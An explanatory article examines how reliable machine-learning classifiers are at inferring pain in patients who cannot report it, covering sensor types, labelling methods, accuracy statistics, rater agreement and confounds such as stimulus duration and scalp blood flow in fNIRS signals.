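# How reliable are AI classifiers that infer pain in patients who cannot report it?

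## What a pain classifier is and who it is meant for

A pain classifier is a computer program that estimates a person's pain from a recording of their brain or body, such as blood oxygen in the brain or sweat on the fingers. Its output is usually a category such as "no pain", "low pain" or "high pain". To build one, developers collect labelled recordings, and a machine-learning algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. *A systematic review of neurophysiological sensing for the assessment of acute pain* (Fernandez-Rojas, Brown and colleagues, 2023) covered 48 studies of non-invasive sensors for short-lived pain, published between 2013 and 2022.

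Most patients do not need such a program because a nurse can ask them about their pain. Researchers propose it for non-verbal patients, meaning those who cannot give a usable report of pain, even if they make sounds or say some words.

### Pain and nociception

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with ...". It adopted this wording in 2020 to replace a 1979 definition that ended with "or described in terms of such damage". Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Revised IASP definition of pain* that the old phrase implied a person had to be able to talk. The task force first tried "perceived as such damage" but dropped it because it also risked excluding newborns and people with severe intellectual disabilities. In *Terminology matters*, Canepa, Raffini and Ramenghi (2024) also object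 to the old explanatory note, which said that each person learns the word "pain" through early injuries, because this makes little sense for a newborn. The 2020 notes state that "inability to communicate does not negate the possibility" of pain.

During the revision, the philosophers Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea wrote to the task force that the 1979 text confused what it is for someone to be in pain with how others can tell. A classifier addresses only the second question, and its output is evidence about an experience that only the patient can access directly.

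Nociception is the nervous system's processing of harmful or potentially harmful stimuli. It starts in nerve endings in the skin or organs and runs to the spinal cord, whose circuits can pull a limb away or raise the heart rate without the brain. Pain needs a working brain, and either can occur without the other. *Nociception versus Pain*, a page from the University of California, San Francisco, gives an example of each case. A patient under general anaesthesia whose heart rate and blood pressure jump when the surgeon cuts shows nociception without pain. A person with nerve pain after a stroke can hurt without nociception. A program that reads heart rate or sweating could therefore detect pain in someone who feels none, or miss it in someone who is suffering.

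### The patients, and how clinicians judge their pain now

Infants are the largest group of patients who have never been able to report pain. *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* cites an average of 10 to 14 painful procedures a day for newborns in intensive care. It also states that 50 to 80% of elderly dementia patients are in pain and that they receive much less pain relief than patients without cognitive impairment. In adult intensive care, sedatives, breathing tubes and muscle-blocking drugs prevent patients from speaking, but some patients on a ventilator can still report pain by nodding or pointing to a number.

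The hardest group is people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness, meaning a coma, vegetative state (awake, with no sign of awareness) or minimally conscious state that has lasted at least four weeks after a brain injury. Nobody can be sure whether these patients feel pain. Wade and Hanrahan (2025), in *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?*, argue that these patients probably do, at least while they grimace or groan at a harmful stimulus. They reason that circuits in the brainstem and midbrain withstand injury better than the cortex and can sustain an unpleasant state that the patient neither expects nor remembers. They concede that any research on the question rests on judgement. They also hold that brain scans can help estimate the probability that an unconscious person is feeling pain, but cannot show whether the person is.

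Clinicians now rely on observer scales for all these groups, on which a trained person scores visible behaviour. A common one in intensive care is the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT). *Nociception and pain assessment during suctioning procedures in mechanically ventilated patients* (Shahiri, Richebé and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is scored. A nurse watches for a minute, or for as long as a procedure lasts, and gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for facial expression, body movements, muscle tension and compliance with the ventilator (or, without a breathing tube, vocal sounds). For example, a patient scores 4 out of 8 by lowering the brow, reaching slowly towards a wound, resisting when the nurse bends the arm and setting off ventilator alarms that stop by themselves (1 point each). Shahiri and colleagues count 3 or more as pain, while *The Critical Care Pain Observation Tool for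 Families (CPOT-Fam)* uses a threshold of 2, so a patient who scores exactly 2 counts as being in pain only under the second rule.

The other scales work in much the same way:

- The Behavioral Pain Scale (BPS), also for intensive care, covers the face, the upper limbs and compliance with the ventilator, as Afenigus (2024), in *Evaluating pain in non-verbal critical care patients*, describes.
- Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD) gives up to 2 points each for breathing, negative sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily the patient can be consoled. *Pain as an underrecognized geriatric syndrome in hospitalized older adults* takes 2 or more out of 10 as probable pain.
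- The Nociception Coma Scale-Revised, for brain-injured patients, runs from 0 to 9 over movement, vocal response and facial expression. Its developers removed a fourth part, on visual responses, because scores on it did not change between harmful and harmless stimuli, according to *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness*.

Afenigus cautions that scales of this kind can show whether pain is present but not how strong it is. Observers also make mistakes, and they need some behaviour to observe. *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT) in pediatric patients* rules out using the tool for paralysed or heavily sedated patients. For these patients, nurses have only vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, and Shahiri and colleagues report that neither is a valid sign of pain on its own. A classifier is supposed to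 fill this gap.

### From a recording to an output

The sensors fall into two families. Three common sensors record brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the tiny voltages of active brain cells through electrodes on the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses a large scanner to track the changes in blood flow and oxygen that accompany brain activity. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp and estimates oxygen changes in the outer brain from the light that returns.

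The rest record the body's reaction. Skin conductance, also called electrodermal activity, rises when sweat glands become active. A light sensor on the finger tracks the pulse through changes in blood volume, and a similar sensor estimates blood oxygen saturation. A chest sensor measures the rate and depth of breathing. *AI4Pain*, a University of Canberra dataset that several recent classifiers use, contains all four of these signals and fNIRS from 65 healthy volunteers.

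Joseph, Ghahramani and Fernandez Rojas (2026), in *Real-Time Pain Assessment from Electrodermal Activity Using Deep Learning*, used only the skin conductance from that dataset. Two electrodes on the fingers took 100 readings a second while a device sent ten-second bursts of electrical stimulation to the forearm or the back of the hand. The team had set a low and a high strength for each volunteer beforehand, based on the levels at which the stimulus began to hurt and became hard to tolerate. Readings taken at those two strengths were labeled "low pain" and "high pain", and readings from a minute of rest at the start were labeled "no pain".

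The team next *cleaned* the signal by filtering out changes faster than three cycles a second, which they treated as noise because skin conductance changes slowly. They then cut the trace into ten-second *windows* of 1,000 numbers each.

Conventional classifiers work poorly on 1,000 raw numbers, so the team reduced each window to a smaller set of *features*. They computed six summary statistics, including the mean, the spread and the highest value. They then split the trace into slower and faster components at five levels and computed the same six statistics for each level, which made 36 features. Finally, they compressed these to 12. Conventional classifiers such as logistic regression classified about 75% of the windows correctly. The team also trained a neural network that takes the 1,000 numbers directly and learns its own features by sliding small filters along the trace, and it classified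 79% correctly.

The network's *output* is three probabilities, one per category. The program displays the category with the highest probability and shows that probability as a "confidence". A confidence of 0.9 means that the network strongly favours that category over the other two, and does not measure how much the person hurts.

The 79% accuracy came from cross-validation, in which the team trained the network on some volunteers and tested it on others, in rotation. They then ran it live on 15 new people, with an output every second, and accuracy fell to 73%. In most of the extra errors, the network labelled high pain as low.

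Brain signals go through the same stages, but with heavier cleaning and many more features. Safari, Ghahramani and Fernandez Rojas (2026), in *Connectivity-Based Pain Recognition from fNIRS*, used 24 light channels over the front of the brain. They described each ten-second window with 1,380 numbers measuring how the channels rose and fell together.

### Counting right and wrong answers

To score a classifier, researchers compare its outputs with a reference standard: what the person reported, how strong the stimulus was, or how an observer rated the behaviour. Imagine 100 windows, 50 of them with pain according to the reference standard, and a classifier that gives these results:

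| Reference standard | Output "pain" | Output "no pain" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No pain | 15 | 35 | 50 |

Accuracy is the share of all windows that the classifier gets right, which here is (40 + 35) / 100, or 75%. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of pain windows that it detects, 40 / 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of pain-free windows that it labels pain-free, 35 / 50, or 70%. Researchers also call a signal specific to pain if it responds to pain and not to other intense or unpleasant events. A classifier can score high on the specificity statistic even though its signal is not specific to pain, if the pain-free windows contain nothing more upsetting than rest.

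A pain classifier usually computes a score and reports pain when the score exceeds a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more pain but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pain window scores higher than a randomly chosen pain-free one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The same measures apply to observer scales. For adults scored on the CPOT, the AUCs cited in the pediatric validation study range from 0.72 to 0.91, with sensitivity from 67 to 93% and specificity from 46 to 90%. At 46% specificity, nurses would flag more than half of the pain-free patients.

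None of these numbers means much without the chance level, the score that guessing would get. It is 50% with two equally common categories and 33% with three, but it can be very high when some categories are more common than others. If only 10 windows in 100 contained pain, a program that always output "no pain" would be 90% accurate with a recall of zero. If its recall and specificity stayed the same, the imaginary classifier in the table would find 8 of the 10 pain windows and raise 27 false alarms.

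The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on which categories a study includes as much as on how many. In *Empirical comparison of deep learning models for fNIRS pain decoding*, Fernandez Rojas, Joseph and colleagues (2024) reached 91.2% accuracy with four categories, where guessing would give 25%. The categories were mild cold pain, severe cold pain, mild heat pain and severe heat pain. Because there was no pain-free category, the figure measures how well the network told painful stimuli apart, but not whether it could tell pain from no pain.

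Safari and colleagues' best result with their chosen set of 700 features was 69.6% accuracy over three equally common categories, about twice the chance level. Recall was about 98 to 100% for no pain, but only 53 to 58% for low pain and 50 to 55% for high pain. A program that identified every no-pain case and guessed at random between low and high pain would score 67%.

### Reliability and validity

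A measure is reliable if it gives the same output for the same state, and valid if its output tracks what it is supposed to measure, in this case pain. A measure can be reliable without being valid, as heart rate was in a study by Shahiri and colleagues. They followed 39 intensive-care patients on ventilators through suctioning of the mouth or airway, which many patients find painful. Fifteen minutes afterwards, heart rate had returned to its level before the procedure, as a reliable measure at rest should. During the procedure, it was not significantly related to how much pain the patients reported or showed.

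The study's main subject was the Nociception Level index (NOL), a number from 0 to 100 that a commercial finger probe computes from pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature. It also returned to its earlier values after suctioning. Assessing its validity is more complicated and requires several kinds of evidence.

*Criterion validity* is agreement with the best available reference standard. Eighteen of the patients were conscious and could rate their pain. The half who rated it 4 or more out of 10 had a median index of 42, compared with 23 for the rest. For the 21 who could not report, the team had to use the CPOT as the reference instead, and the index barely differed between patients with and without signs of pain (24 compared with 20). The team attributes this to the small sample. That may be right, but this test still doesn't support the index in the patients who need it.

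A measure of pain has *construct validity* if it behaves as expected from an account of pain: it rises with painful events, stays low for harmless ones, and changes with other aspects of the experience. The index rose far more during suctioning than during the inflation of a blood-pressure cuff, with medians of 26 and 9. It showed no relation to how distressing the patients found the suctioning, although some may have misunderstood that question. Of the nine conscious patients who rated their pain below 4, seven denied having any pain, yet the group's median index was 23, about double the conscious patients' level during cuff inflation. This pattern seems to fit an index of nociception better than an index of pain.

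*External validity* is whether a result holds for other people, places and conditions. Joseph and colleagues' live test partly tested this with 15 new people, but they were volunteers with an average age of 27, and the team used the same sensors and stimulation as in training. Conditions are harder in intensive care. Shahiri and colleagues excluded patients with irregular heartbeats, dementia or high doses of drugs that narrow the blood vessels, and the probe still failed to produce a signal in 9 of the 53 people they enrolled.

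## What the pain labels measure

A classifier learns about pain only from its training labels, which can come from the strength of a stimulus, the person's own report or an observer's rating. If the labels record the temperature of a metal plate, the classifier learns to estimate temperature, and it estimates pain only to the extent that the two are correlated. Developers usually test it against the same kind of labels, so the test cannot reveal what the labels leave out.

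### Where the labels come from

Laboratory studies often use stimulus strength as the pain label because the equipment records it exactly, but the same strength does not hurt everyone equally. In *Quantitative sensory testing in the German Research Network on Neuropathic Pain (DFNS)*, Rolke, Baron and colleagues (2006) tested 180 healthy people and found that women felt pain from milder stimuli than men did. People aged 40 and over were less sensitive to heat and cold than younger people, and the face was more sensitive than the foot.

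Developers therefore often tailor the levels to each volunteer. *Physiological and behavioral profiling for nociceptive pain estimation using personalized multitask learning* (2017) describes this procedure for BioVid, a public database of recordings from 87 people. The researchers held a thermode, a plate that heats or cools the skin, against each person's right arm. They found the temperatures at which the heat began to hurt (the pain threshold) and at which the pain became unacceptable (the pain tolerance). They added two levels in between and applied each of the four temperatures 20 times, for four seconds at a time.

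A label based on the stimulus leaves out anything that changes the pain while the stimulus stays the same, such as attention, expectation or skin that is already sore. Fernandez Rojas, Hirachan and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal physiological sensing for the assessment of acute pain*, measured part of this variation in pain. They gave 22 volunteers electric shocks at each person's pain threshold and tolerance, and asked for a rating from 0 to 10 after every shock. The threshold shocks averaged about 3.4 and the tolerance shocks about 8.5, so the labels "low pain" and "high pain" put the shocks in the right order on average. But the ratings of the threshold shocks had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If those ratings followed a bell curve, about a third of the shocks labeled "low pain" were rated below 2 or above 5.

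Self-report labels record what a person says about their pain. In *Acute pain intensity monitoring with the classification of multiple physiological parameters*, researchers applied heat and electrical stimuli to 30 volunteers and sorted the physiological recordings into no pain, mild pain, and moderate or severe pain by the volunteers' own scores. Two identical shocks can therefore get different labels if a volunteer rated one as more painful. The classifier matched 70.6% of the labels.

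Self-reported pain scores have no common unit, because people and laboratories use the numbers differently. In *Multi-task multiple kernel machines for personalized pain recognition from functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (2018), a score of 3 out of 10 meant that the volunteer was strongly aware of an electrical stimulus but felt no pain. In the 2023 study, 0 meant no pain, and shocks that had just become painful scored a little over 3. A program trained on the first group to treat a 3 as painless would mislabel many painful shocks in the second.

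Observer ratings can be used for patients who cannot report their pain, but they record only the behaviour the patient shows. Fernandez Rojas, Hirachan and colleagues add that observer scales need highly skilled raters and often capture only a single moment.

Self-report is the best reference standard, but the patients who most need a classifier cannot give it. Developers can train on people who do report and assume that the same signals indicate pain in a newborn or a sedated adult. Or they can train on non-reporting patients using an observer's ratings, but then the classifier learns to reproduce a judgement that a nurse could already make, although it could do so around the clock. With either method, developers cannot directly check whether the classifier detects pain in the patients it is meant for. When the NOL index barely differed between non-reporting patients with and without signs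 of pain on the CPOT, either measure could have been wrong.

### How stimulus length could produce a 94% score

Fernandez Rojas, Huang and Ou (2019), in *A Machine Learning Approach for the Identification of a Biomarker*, looked for a marker of pain in fNIRS recordings that could help people who cannot speak. They placed a thermode on the back of the left hand of 18 healthy volunteers, 15 of them men. The thermode started at 32 °C and gradually became hotter or colder until the volunteer pressed a button, either when they first felt pain (the threshold test) or when they could bear no more (the tolerance test). Each volunteer did both tests three times with heat and three times with cold, which produced 216 recordings in four equal categories: low heat, high heat, low cold and high cold.

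The team computed 69 features from the light signals. Its best classifier used 25 of them and correctly classified 94.17% of recordings from volunteers it was not trained on, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Neither this classifier nor the 2024 deep-learning comparison, which reused these recordings, included a pain-free category, although the team had recorded a minute of rest.

The volunteers' own judgement set the labels, although the paper states that the labels rest on temperature readings "and not on self reports". The machine recorded the temperature at which the volunteer pressed the button. "Low heat" means that the volunteer signalled the start of pain while the plate was warming up.

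The button press also determined how long each stimulus lasted. The paper gives no speed for the temperature change, but it follows the protocol of Rolke and colleagues, in which the plate moves by 1 °C per second until the press and then returns to 32 °C at about 5 °C per second. Their aim was to find a temperature for use in diagnosing nerve damage, so it did not matter to them that some tests took longer than others. *Pain sensitivity in men who have never experienced a headache* reports the same starting temperature and speed. If the 2019 team used these settings too, its median temperatures imply the following durations:

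| Category | Median temperature at the button press, over three rounds | Change from 32 °C | Estimated time to the press | Estimated time including the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low heat | 42.7 to 43.0 °C | about 11 °C | 11 s | 13 s |
| High heat | 48.0 to 49.7 °C | about 17 °C | 17 s | 20 s |
| Low cold | 12.1 to 12.5 °C | about 20 °C | 20 s | 24 s |
| High cold | 1.5 to 3.4 °C | about 30 °C | 30 s | 36 s |

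The four categories therefore probably differed in stimulus duration as well as in pain. The team's top-ranked feature was time to peak, the time blood oxygen took to reach its highest value, and a longer stimulus tends to produce a later peak. Eleven of the next twelve features describe slow fluctuations in frequency bands that the team chose partly because they match the period of the stimulation, so these features could also reflect duration.

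The team reports a spread of about 2 to 3 °C around each median, or 2 to 3 seconds at this speed. If the durations follow bell curves with that spread, a rough calculation suggests that a program given only the length of each stimulus would pick the right category about 80% of the time. Most of its mistakes would be between high heat and low cold, whose estimated lengths are only three seconds apart.

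The study's design suggests that the classifier may have relied on duration but does not prove it. The brain may respond to cold and heat with different timing even when both last equally long, and the reported 94% is well above 80%. The team could have tested the duration explanation by using stimuli of equal length or by training a second program on the durations alone, but the paper reports neither. In the 2024 comparison, Fernandez Rojas and colleagues tried windows from 10 to 60 seconds and got the best results with 30 seconds, about the length of the longest stimulus. That fits the duration explanation, but a longer window also captures more of the slow blood-oxygen response.

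Another possible flaw is that some "high pain" labels mark the device's safety limit instead of the volunteer's pain tolerance. The device in the original protocol stops at 0 °C and 50 °C to protect the skin. By the third round, the 2019 volunteers' median tolerance was 49.7 °C for heat and 1.45 °C for cold. If their device had the same limits, some of them would have reached a limit before their own tolerance.

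Researchers still use this design. *Evoked fNIRS Signals for Isolated Pain Event Classification* (2026), a public dataset from 16 people, includes the same four tests and time stamps for the button presses. Anyone could use it to check how much of a classifier's score comes from duration.

### AI4Pain: shocks compared with rest

All the shocks in AI4Pain last ten seconds, so their length does not indicate their strength. According to *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025), the 65 volunteers (23 women) were aged 17 to 52, and the dataset holds 780 low-pain trials, 780 high-pain trials and 65 one-minute baselines. That makes 12 shocks of each strength per person.

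As in BioVid, the strengths match each volunteer's own pain threshold and tolerance, according to *A Unified Tokenization Framework for Pain Recognition using Heterogeneous 3D Modalities* (2026). In the 2023 study with 22 volunteers, from the same Canberra university, researchers found these levels by gradually raising the current until the volunteer reported reaching each one. They used those two settings for the rest of the session, in a varied order, with a 40-second rest after each rating. Calibration of this kind is an advantage of the dataset because "low pain" should mean a roughly similar experience for everyone, at least at the start.

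AI4Pain has no painless stimulus, and its "no pain" recordings come from rest. Every pain recording includes an electric current, a tingling or twitching arm and possibly a volunteer bracing for the next shock, while the resting recordings include none of these. A program can therefore separate the two by detecting shocks without detecting pain. The 2023 team acknowledges that stress, anxiety and anticipation may affect results from its similar protocol.

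The baseline also comes before the first shock, so a signal that drifts during the session could separate "no pain" from the other categories. Safari and colleagues partly dealt with this by taking six ten-second windows per person from the baseline and six from the pauses before later shocks, which also gave them equal numbers in all three categories. But the added windows still contain rest, which may be why their classifier found nearly all of the no-pain windows but could hardly tell low pain from high.

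*Specificity of hemodynamic brain responses to painful stimuli* (2015) reports that in 11 healthy people, both painless and painful electrical stimuli changed the fNIRS signal over the primary somatosensory cortex, the strip of brain that processes touch. AI4Pain's fNIRS channels sit over the front of the brain, so the result may not carry over exactly. The dataset can't be used to check this because it contains no painless shocks.

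Some other datasets do include a painless comparison. In the 2018 fNIRS study, 20 volunteers each received six painful and six painless shocks per session, in random order and all five seconds long. The painless shocks are close to an ideal control because they differ from the painful ones mainly in strength and in whether they hurt. But the researchers trained their classifier to separate the painful shocks from the baseline, so its labels left out the painless shocks.

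*Towards Generalizable Learning Models for EEG-Based Identification of Pain Perception* (2025) uses a different control, unpleasant but painless high-pitched tones. Its 108 volunteers heard these tones and felt painful heat on the forearm, adjusted to their own pain thresholds. A classifier must detect more than unpleasantness to separate the two conditions, but it may have learned to tell touch from hearing. Ruling that out would require a painless stimulus on the same patch of skin.

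AI4Pain is also the basis of a yearly competition. In AI4PAIN's *Data and Protocol* (2025), the organisers ask entrants to sort recordings into no pain, low pain and high pain. They supply labels for 53 of the volunteers and withhold those of the other 12 for the final scoring. AI4PAIN's *Data and Protocol* (2026) replaces these categories with no pain, hand pain and arm pain. A classifier trained on the new labels has to identify where the current entered the body, and the categories no longer distinguish shocks by strength. Neither edition has a category for painless stimulation.

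### How far raters agree

Observers can mislabel pain, and researchers usually check for this by having two people rate the same patients. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that both people rate the same. Cohen's kappa corrects this share for the agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

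Agreement between raters shows that a rating is reliable, but not that it is valid. Suppose two nurses rate windows, half of which contain pain, and each nurse is right 85% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in about 72% of the windows (0.85 × 0.85) and both are wrong in about 2% (0.15 × 0.15). They agree on 74.5%, and since chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.49, which looks mediocre for two fairly good raters. If both nurses instead judge only by grimacing and make exactly the same mistakes, kappa is 1, but each is still wrong 15% of the time.

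Raters with different roles may also respond to different things. *Event-Aligned Analysis of Multi-Rater Pain Assessments Using Continuous Wearable Physiology* (Farahani, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 patients during procedures for spinal pain. The patient, a nurse and a clinician each rated the pain from 0 to 10 at irregular intervals, while a wristband recorded the patient's skin conductance, heart rate and skin temperature. Whenever a rater's score rose by at least one point, the team marked an event for that rater and examined the signals from the preceding 15 seconds.

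The three groups reported similar numbers of pain increases (47 by patients, 46 by nurses and 41 by clinicians), but at different times. The size of the reported changes differed most between patients and clinicians. Some of this difference may be due to real changes in pain, since the team compared ratings made up to ten minutes apart. The team did not calculate kappa or a similar coefficient, so the study does not show how much of the agreement was due to chance.

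Heart rate and skin conductance tended to rise before a clinician reported more pain, but heart rate tended to fall before a patient did. If this pattern is real, a classifier trained on the clinicians' labels would learn to treat a rising heart rate as a sign of pain, and one trained on the patients' labels might learn the opposite. The difference may arise because clinicians take visible signs of arousal into account when they rate pain. A classifier that uses heart rate would then match the clinician because both rely on signs of arousal, so the match would be weak evidence of what the patient feels.

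Farahani and colleagues call these results exploratory. Only 12 patients contributed events for each type of rater, most of them several events each, and the researchers ran no formal significance tests. They also note that anticipation, movement or the timing of medication could have produced the differences.

### Scoring a classifier against an imperfect rater

Rater errors distort the score as well as the training. Take 200 windows, half of them with pain, and a rater who is right about 170 of them, or 85%. Here is how three imaginary classifiers would do if the rater's labels were the reference standard:

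| Classifier | True accuracy | Score against the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 85% |
| Makes mistakes in 10% of windows, unrelated to the rater's | 90% | 78% |
| Copies the rater, mistakes included | 85% | 100% |

If a rater is right about pain 85% of the time, a perfect classifier scored against that rater's labels gets only 85%. A classifier that is right 90% of the time gets 78% if its errors are independent of the rater's, because it matches the rater when both are right (0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%) and when both are wrong (0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5%). It is more accurate than the rater, yet it scores 22 points lower than a program that copies the rater exactly, which gets 100%.

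A classifier that scores 85% against this rater could have a true accuracy anywhere from 70% to 100%. It disagrees with the rater on 30 windows. If those are the 30 windows the rater got wrong, the classifier is right on every window. If the rater got those 30 right, the classifier is wrong on them and also repeats the rater's 30 mistakes, so its true accuracy is 70%.

The rater's random mistakes do limited harm in training because nothing in the signals predicts them and they tend to average out over many recordings. A classifier can become better than the rater who labelled its data, although its score will not show this. Systematic mistakes do more harm because the classifier can learn them. Suppose all 30 mistakes are painful windows from patients who hardly move, which the rater labelled "no pain". A classifier that learns to call such patients pain-free scores 100% for accuracy and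 recall against the rater's labels but finds only 70 of the 100 painful windows. Patients who hardly move are among those researchers propose to use these classifiers for.

Researchers can estimate how often a rater is right about pain by comparing the ratings with self-reports, but only in patients who can report. The rater may be less accurate with patients who cannot, and there are no self-reports to check those ratings against.

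## Skin blood flow in optical brain signals

Light from an fNIRS sensor passes through the scalp on its way into and out of the head, so the signal depends on blood in the skin as well as the brain. Painful stimuli change both. A classifier that seems to recognise pain from brain activity may therefore have learned to recognise a change in blood flow in the skin of the forehead.

### From light to haemoglobin

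Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, absorbs near-infrared light. Haemoglobin with oxygen (oxyhaemoglobin) and without it (deoxyhaemoglobin) absorb different amounts, except at a wavelength of about 800 nanometres. An fNIRS device therefore shines light of at least two wavelengths into the head, usually one above 800 nanometres and one below, and a detector a few centimetres away measures how much comes back. When brain cells become active, the vessels around them widen and deliver more oxygen than the cells use, so oxyhaemoglobin rises and deoxyhaemoglobin falls.

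Researchers convert the change in light into a change in haemoglobin with the modified Beer-Lambert law, as in *Quantifying tissue optical properties of human heads in vivo*. For each wavelength:

ΔOD = L × (a₁ × ΔHbR + a₂ × ΔHbO)

ΔOD is the change in optical density, the logarithm of the ratio between the amounts of light returning at two moments. ΔHbR and ΔHbO are the changes in deoxyhaemoglobin and oxyhaemoglobin. The constants a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly each form absorbs that wavelength, and L is the distance the light travels through tissue. One wavelength gives one equation with two unknowns, so the device needs a second wavelength.

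Most devices cannot measure L, because light scatters inside the head and takes a winding path. Researchers estimate it by multiplying the distance between source and detector by an assumed factor. The 2015 study of mild and painful shocks, *Specificity of hemodynamic brain responses to painful stimuli*, used a factor of 6. Lemaire, Barone and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing short-channel regression in fNIRS*, used 0.1, the default in their software. For the same loss of light at the same spacing, the second factor gives a haemoglobin change 60 times as large. A classifier trained on one laboratory's unscaled values could misclassify another's for this reason alone.

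### Adding up the layers

The law above treats the head as one uniform material. A more realistic version adds up the layers:

ΔOD = L(scalp) × A(scalp) + L(skull) × A(skull) + L(brain) × A(brain)

Each A is the bracketed part of the first equation for one layer, and each L is that layer's partial path length, the distance the light travels within it. The detector measures only the total across the layers. Software that applies the one-layer law therefore reports a weighted mixture of scalp, skull and brain changes as a single haemoglobin change.

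According to *Retrieval of chromophore concentration changes in a digital human head model*, the scalp absorbs about 76% of the light energy and the skull about 20%, leaving roughly 4% for everything underneath. Kirilina, Jelzow and colleagues (2012) cite an estimate in *The physiological origin of task-evoked systemic artefacts in functional near infrared spectroscopy* that fNIRS is 10 to 20 times more sensitive to blood changes in the scalp than in the cortex, depending on the sensor spacing and the model of the head.

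Suppose the true ratio is 15, and ignore the skull. A scalp change then counts 15 times as much as an equal brain change, with these results for some invented changes in oxyhaemoglobin (in micromolar, µM, a unit of concentration):

| Change in the brain | Change in the scalp | Signal, expressed as an equivalent brain change |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 µM | none | +1.5 µM |
| none | +0.1 µM | +1.5 µM |
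| +1.5 µM | −0.1 µM | 0 |
| +1.5 µM | −0.2 µM | −1.5 µM |

The second row has no brain response, but its signal looks exactly like the one in the first row. In the third row, the scalp's contribution cancels a real brain response, and in the fourth it makes an increase look like a decrease.

Changes in scalp blood content can add more to an fNIRS signal than brain activity does. Kirilina and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in the blood content of the outermost skin is a change of about 2 µM. Because that layer is thin, only about a tenth of this, or 0.2 µM, would appear in the fNIRS signal. The largest brain response they measured on the forehead was 0.13 µM.

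Placing the detector further from the light source somewhat reduces the influence of skin blood flow. In *Depth Sensitivity and Source-Detector Separations for Near Infrared Spectroscopy*, Strangman, Li and Zhang (2013) ran 3,555 simulations of light in a model of an adult man's head and found that sensitivity to the brain rose steadily as the spacing grew from 20 to 65 millimetres. But less light reaches a more distant detector, which makes the signal noisier. Most studies settle on a spacing of about 30 millimetres.

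### Why pain makes the problem worse

The autonomic nervous system controls skin vessels, heart rate and sweating without conscious effort. Pain activates its sympathetic branch, which speeds up the heart, raises blood pressure and narrows the vessels in much of the skin. Blood flow in the forehead also responds to temperature, mental stress and emotion.

This skin response starts when the painful stimulus starts, so it is correlated with the label. That makes it different from ordinary noise. If researchers average the signal over n shocks, the result is roughly:

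average = brain response + skin response + random noise / √n

Averaging over 100 shocks reduces the random noise to a tenth but leaves the skin response unchanged. More training data does not help either, because the classifier only learns the skin response more precisely. Testing it on new volunteers will not expose the problem if their skin reacts to shocks in the same way.

Kirilina and colleagues give several reasons to expect the worst contamination on the forehead. Skin vessels there seem to narrow more strongly, the air-filled sinuses behind the forehead can put the brain further from the sensor, and frontal brain responses tend to be smaller than those in the areas for touch and movement. This matters for AI4Pain because its fNIRS channels are frontal.

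### Experiments that separate skin from brain

Skin signals appear in fNIRS recordings even without pain. In Kirilina and colleagues' experiment, 15 healthy adults watched words on a screen and pressed buttons according to a rule, in 34-second blocks with 31 seconds of rest between them. They did this once with fNIRS sensors on the forehead and once in an fMRI scanner. Skin conductance and blood pressure rose during the blocks, and the fNIRS signal followed a slow wave that did not look like a brain response. The fMRI scans showed a similar wave in the veins that drain the forehead, which are 1 to 2 millimetres wide and lie 3 to 5 millimetres below the surface.

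The team then split each fNIRS signal into a scalp part, shaped like the wave in the veins, and a brain part, shaped like a brain response. For oxyhaemoglobin, the scalp part was statistically significant in all four channels, at 0.08 to 0.19 µM, while the brain part was significant in only one. Because the fNIRS and fMRI sessions took place at different times, the match depends on the shape of the waves. The physiological recordings support the match, since they show arousal rising and falling with the blocks.

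Kirilina and colleagues also describe a 2011 experiment by Takahashi and others. Volunteers listed words while an fNIRS device and a laser Doppler probe, which measures skin blood flow, recorded from their foreheads. Takahashi's team traced a substantial part of the fNIRS response to the skin. Skin blood flow rose during that task but fell by about 4% in Kirilina's 2012 experiment. The skin response also weakened sharply between the first and second blocks in Takahashi's experiment but not in Kirilina's. A correction that assumes a fixed direction or size for the skin response would therefore fail in one experiment or the other.

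He, Liu and Peng (2015), in *The Scalp Confounds Near-Infrared Signal from Rat Brain*, tested the scalp's effect more directly. They recorded from six anaesthetised rats with intact scalps and compared them with rats from their earlier study, whose scalps they had removed. They gently brushed one hind paw and then pinched it with a clamp, each for ten seconds at a time, and finally injected the other paw with formalin, a long-lasting irritant.

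In the rats without scalps, pinching produced the usual brain pattern of more oxyhaemoglobin and less deoxyhaemoglobin. In the rats with scalps, this pattern appeared nowhere in the image. Total haemoglobin instead fell over a wide area:

| Stimulus | Largest fall in total haemoglobin | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Brushing (painless) | about 10 µM | 30 seconds |
| Pinching | about 50 µM | over 60 seconds |
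| Formalin injection | about 250 µM | over 50 minutes |

The two groups were similar only in the first ten minutes after the injection, when the brain response was apparently strong enough to detect.

He and colleagues think that arousal released noradrenaline, a hormone that narrows skin vessels. If so, the scalp signal could look like a good pain scale, because it grew with the harshness of the stimulus. But the rats were anaesthetised, so they probably felt no pain, and the signal would have reflected nociception instead. The order of the stimuli may also explain some of the increase, since the team always brushed the rats first and injected them last. Each result comes from five or six rats, and the team warns against applying the findings directly to people, partly because a rat's scalp and skull together are only about 2 millimetres thick.

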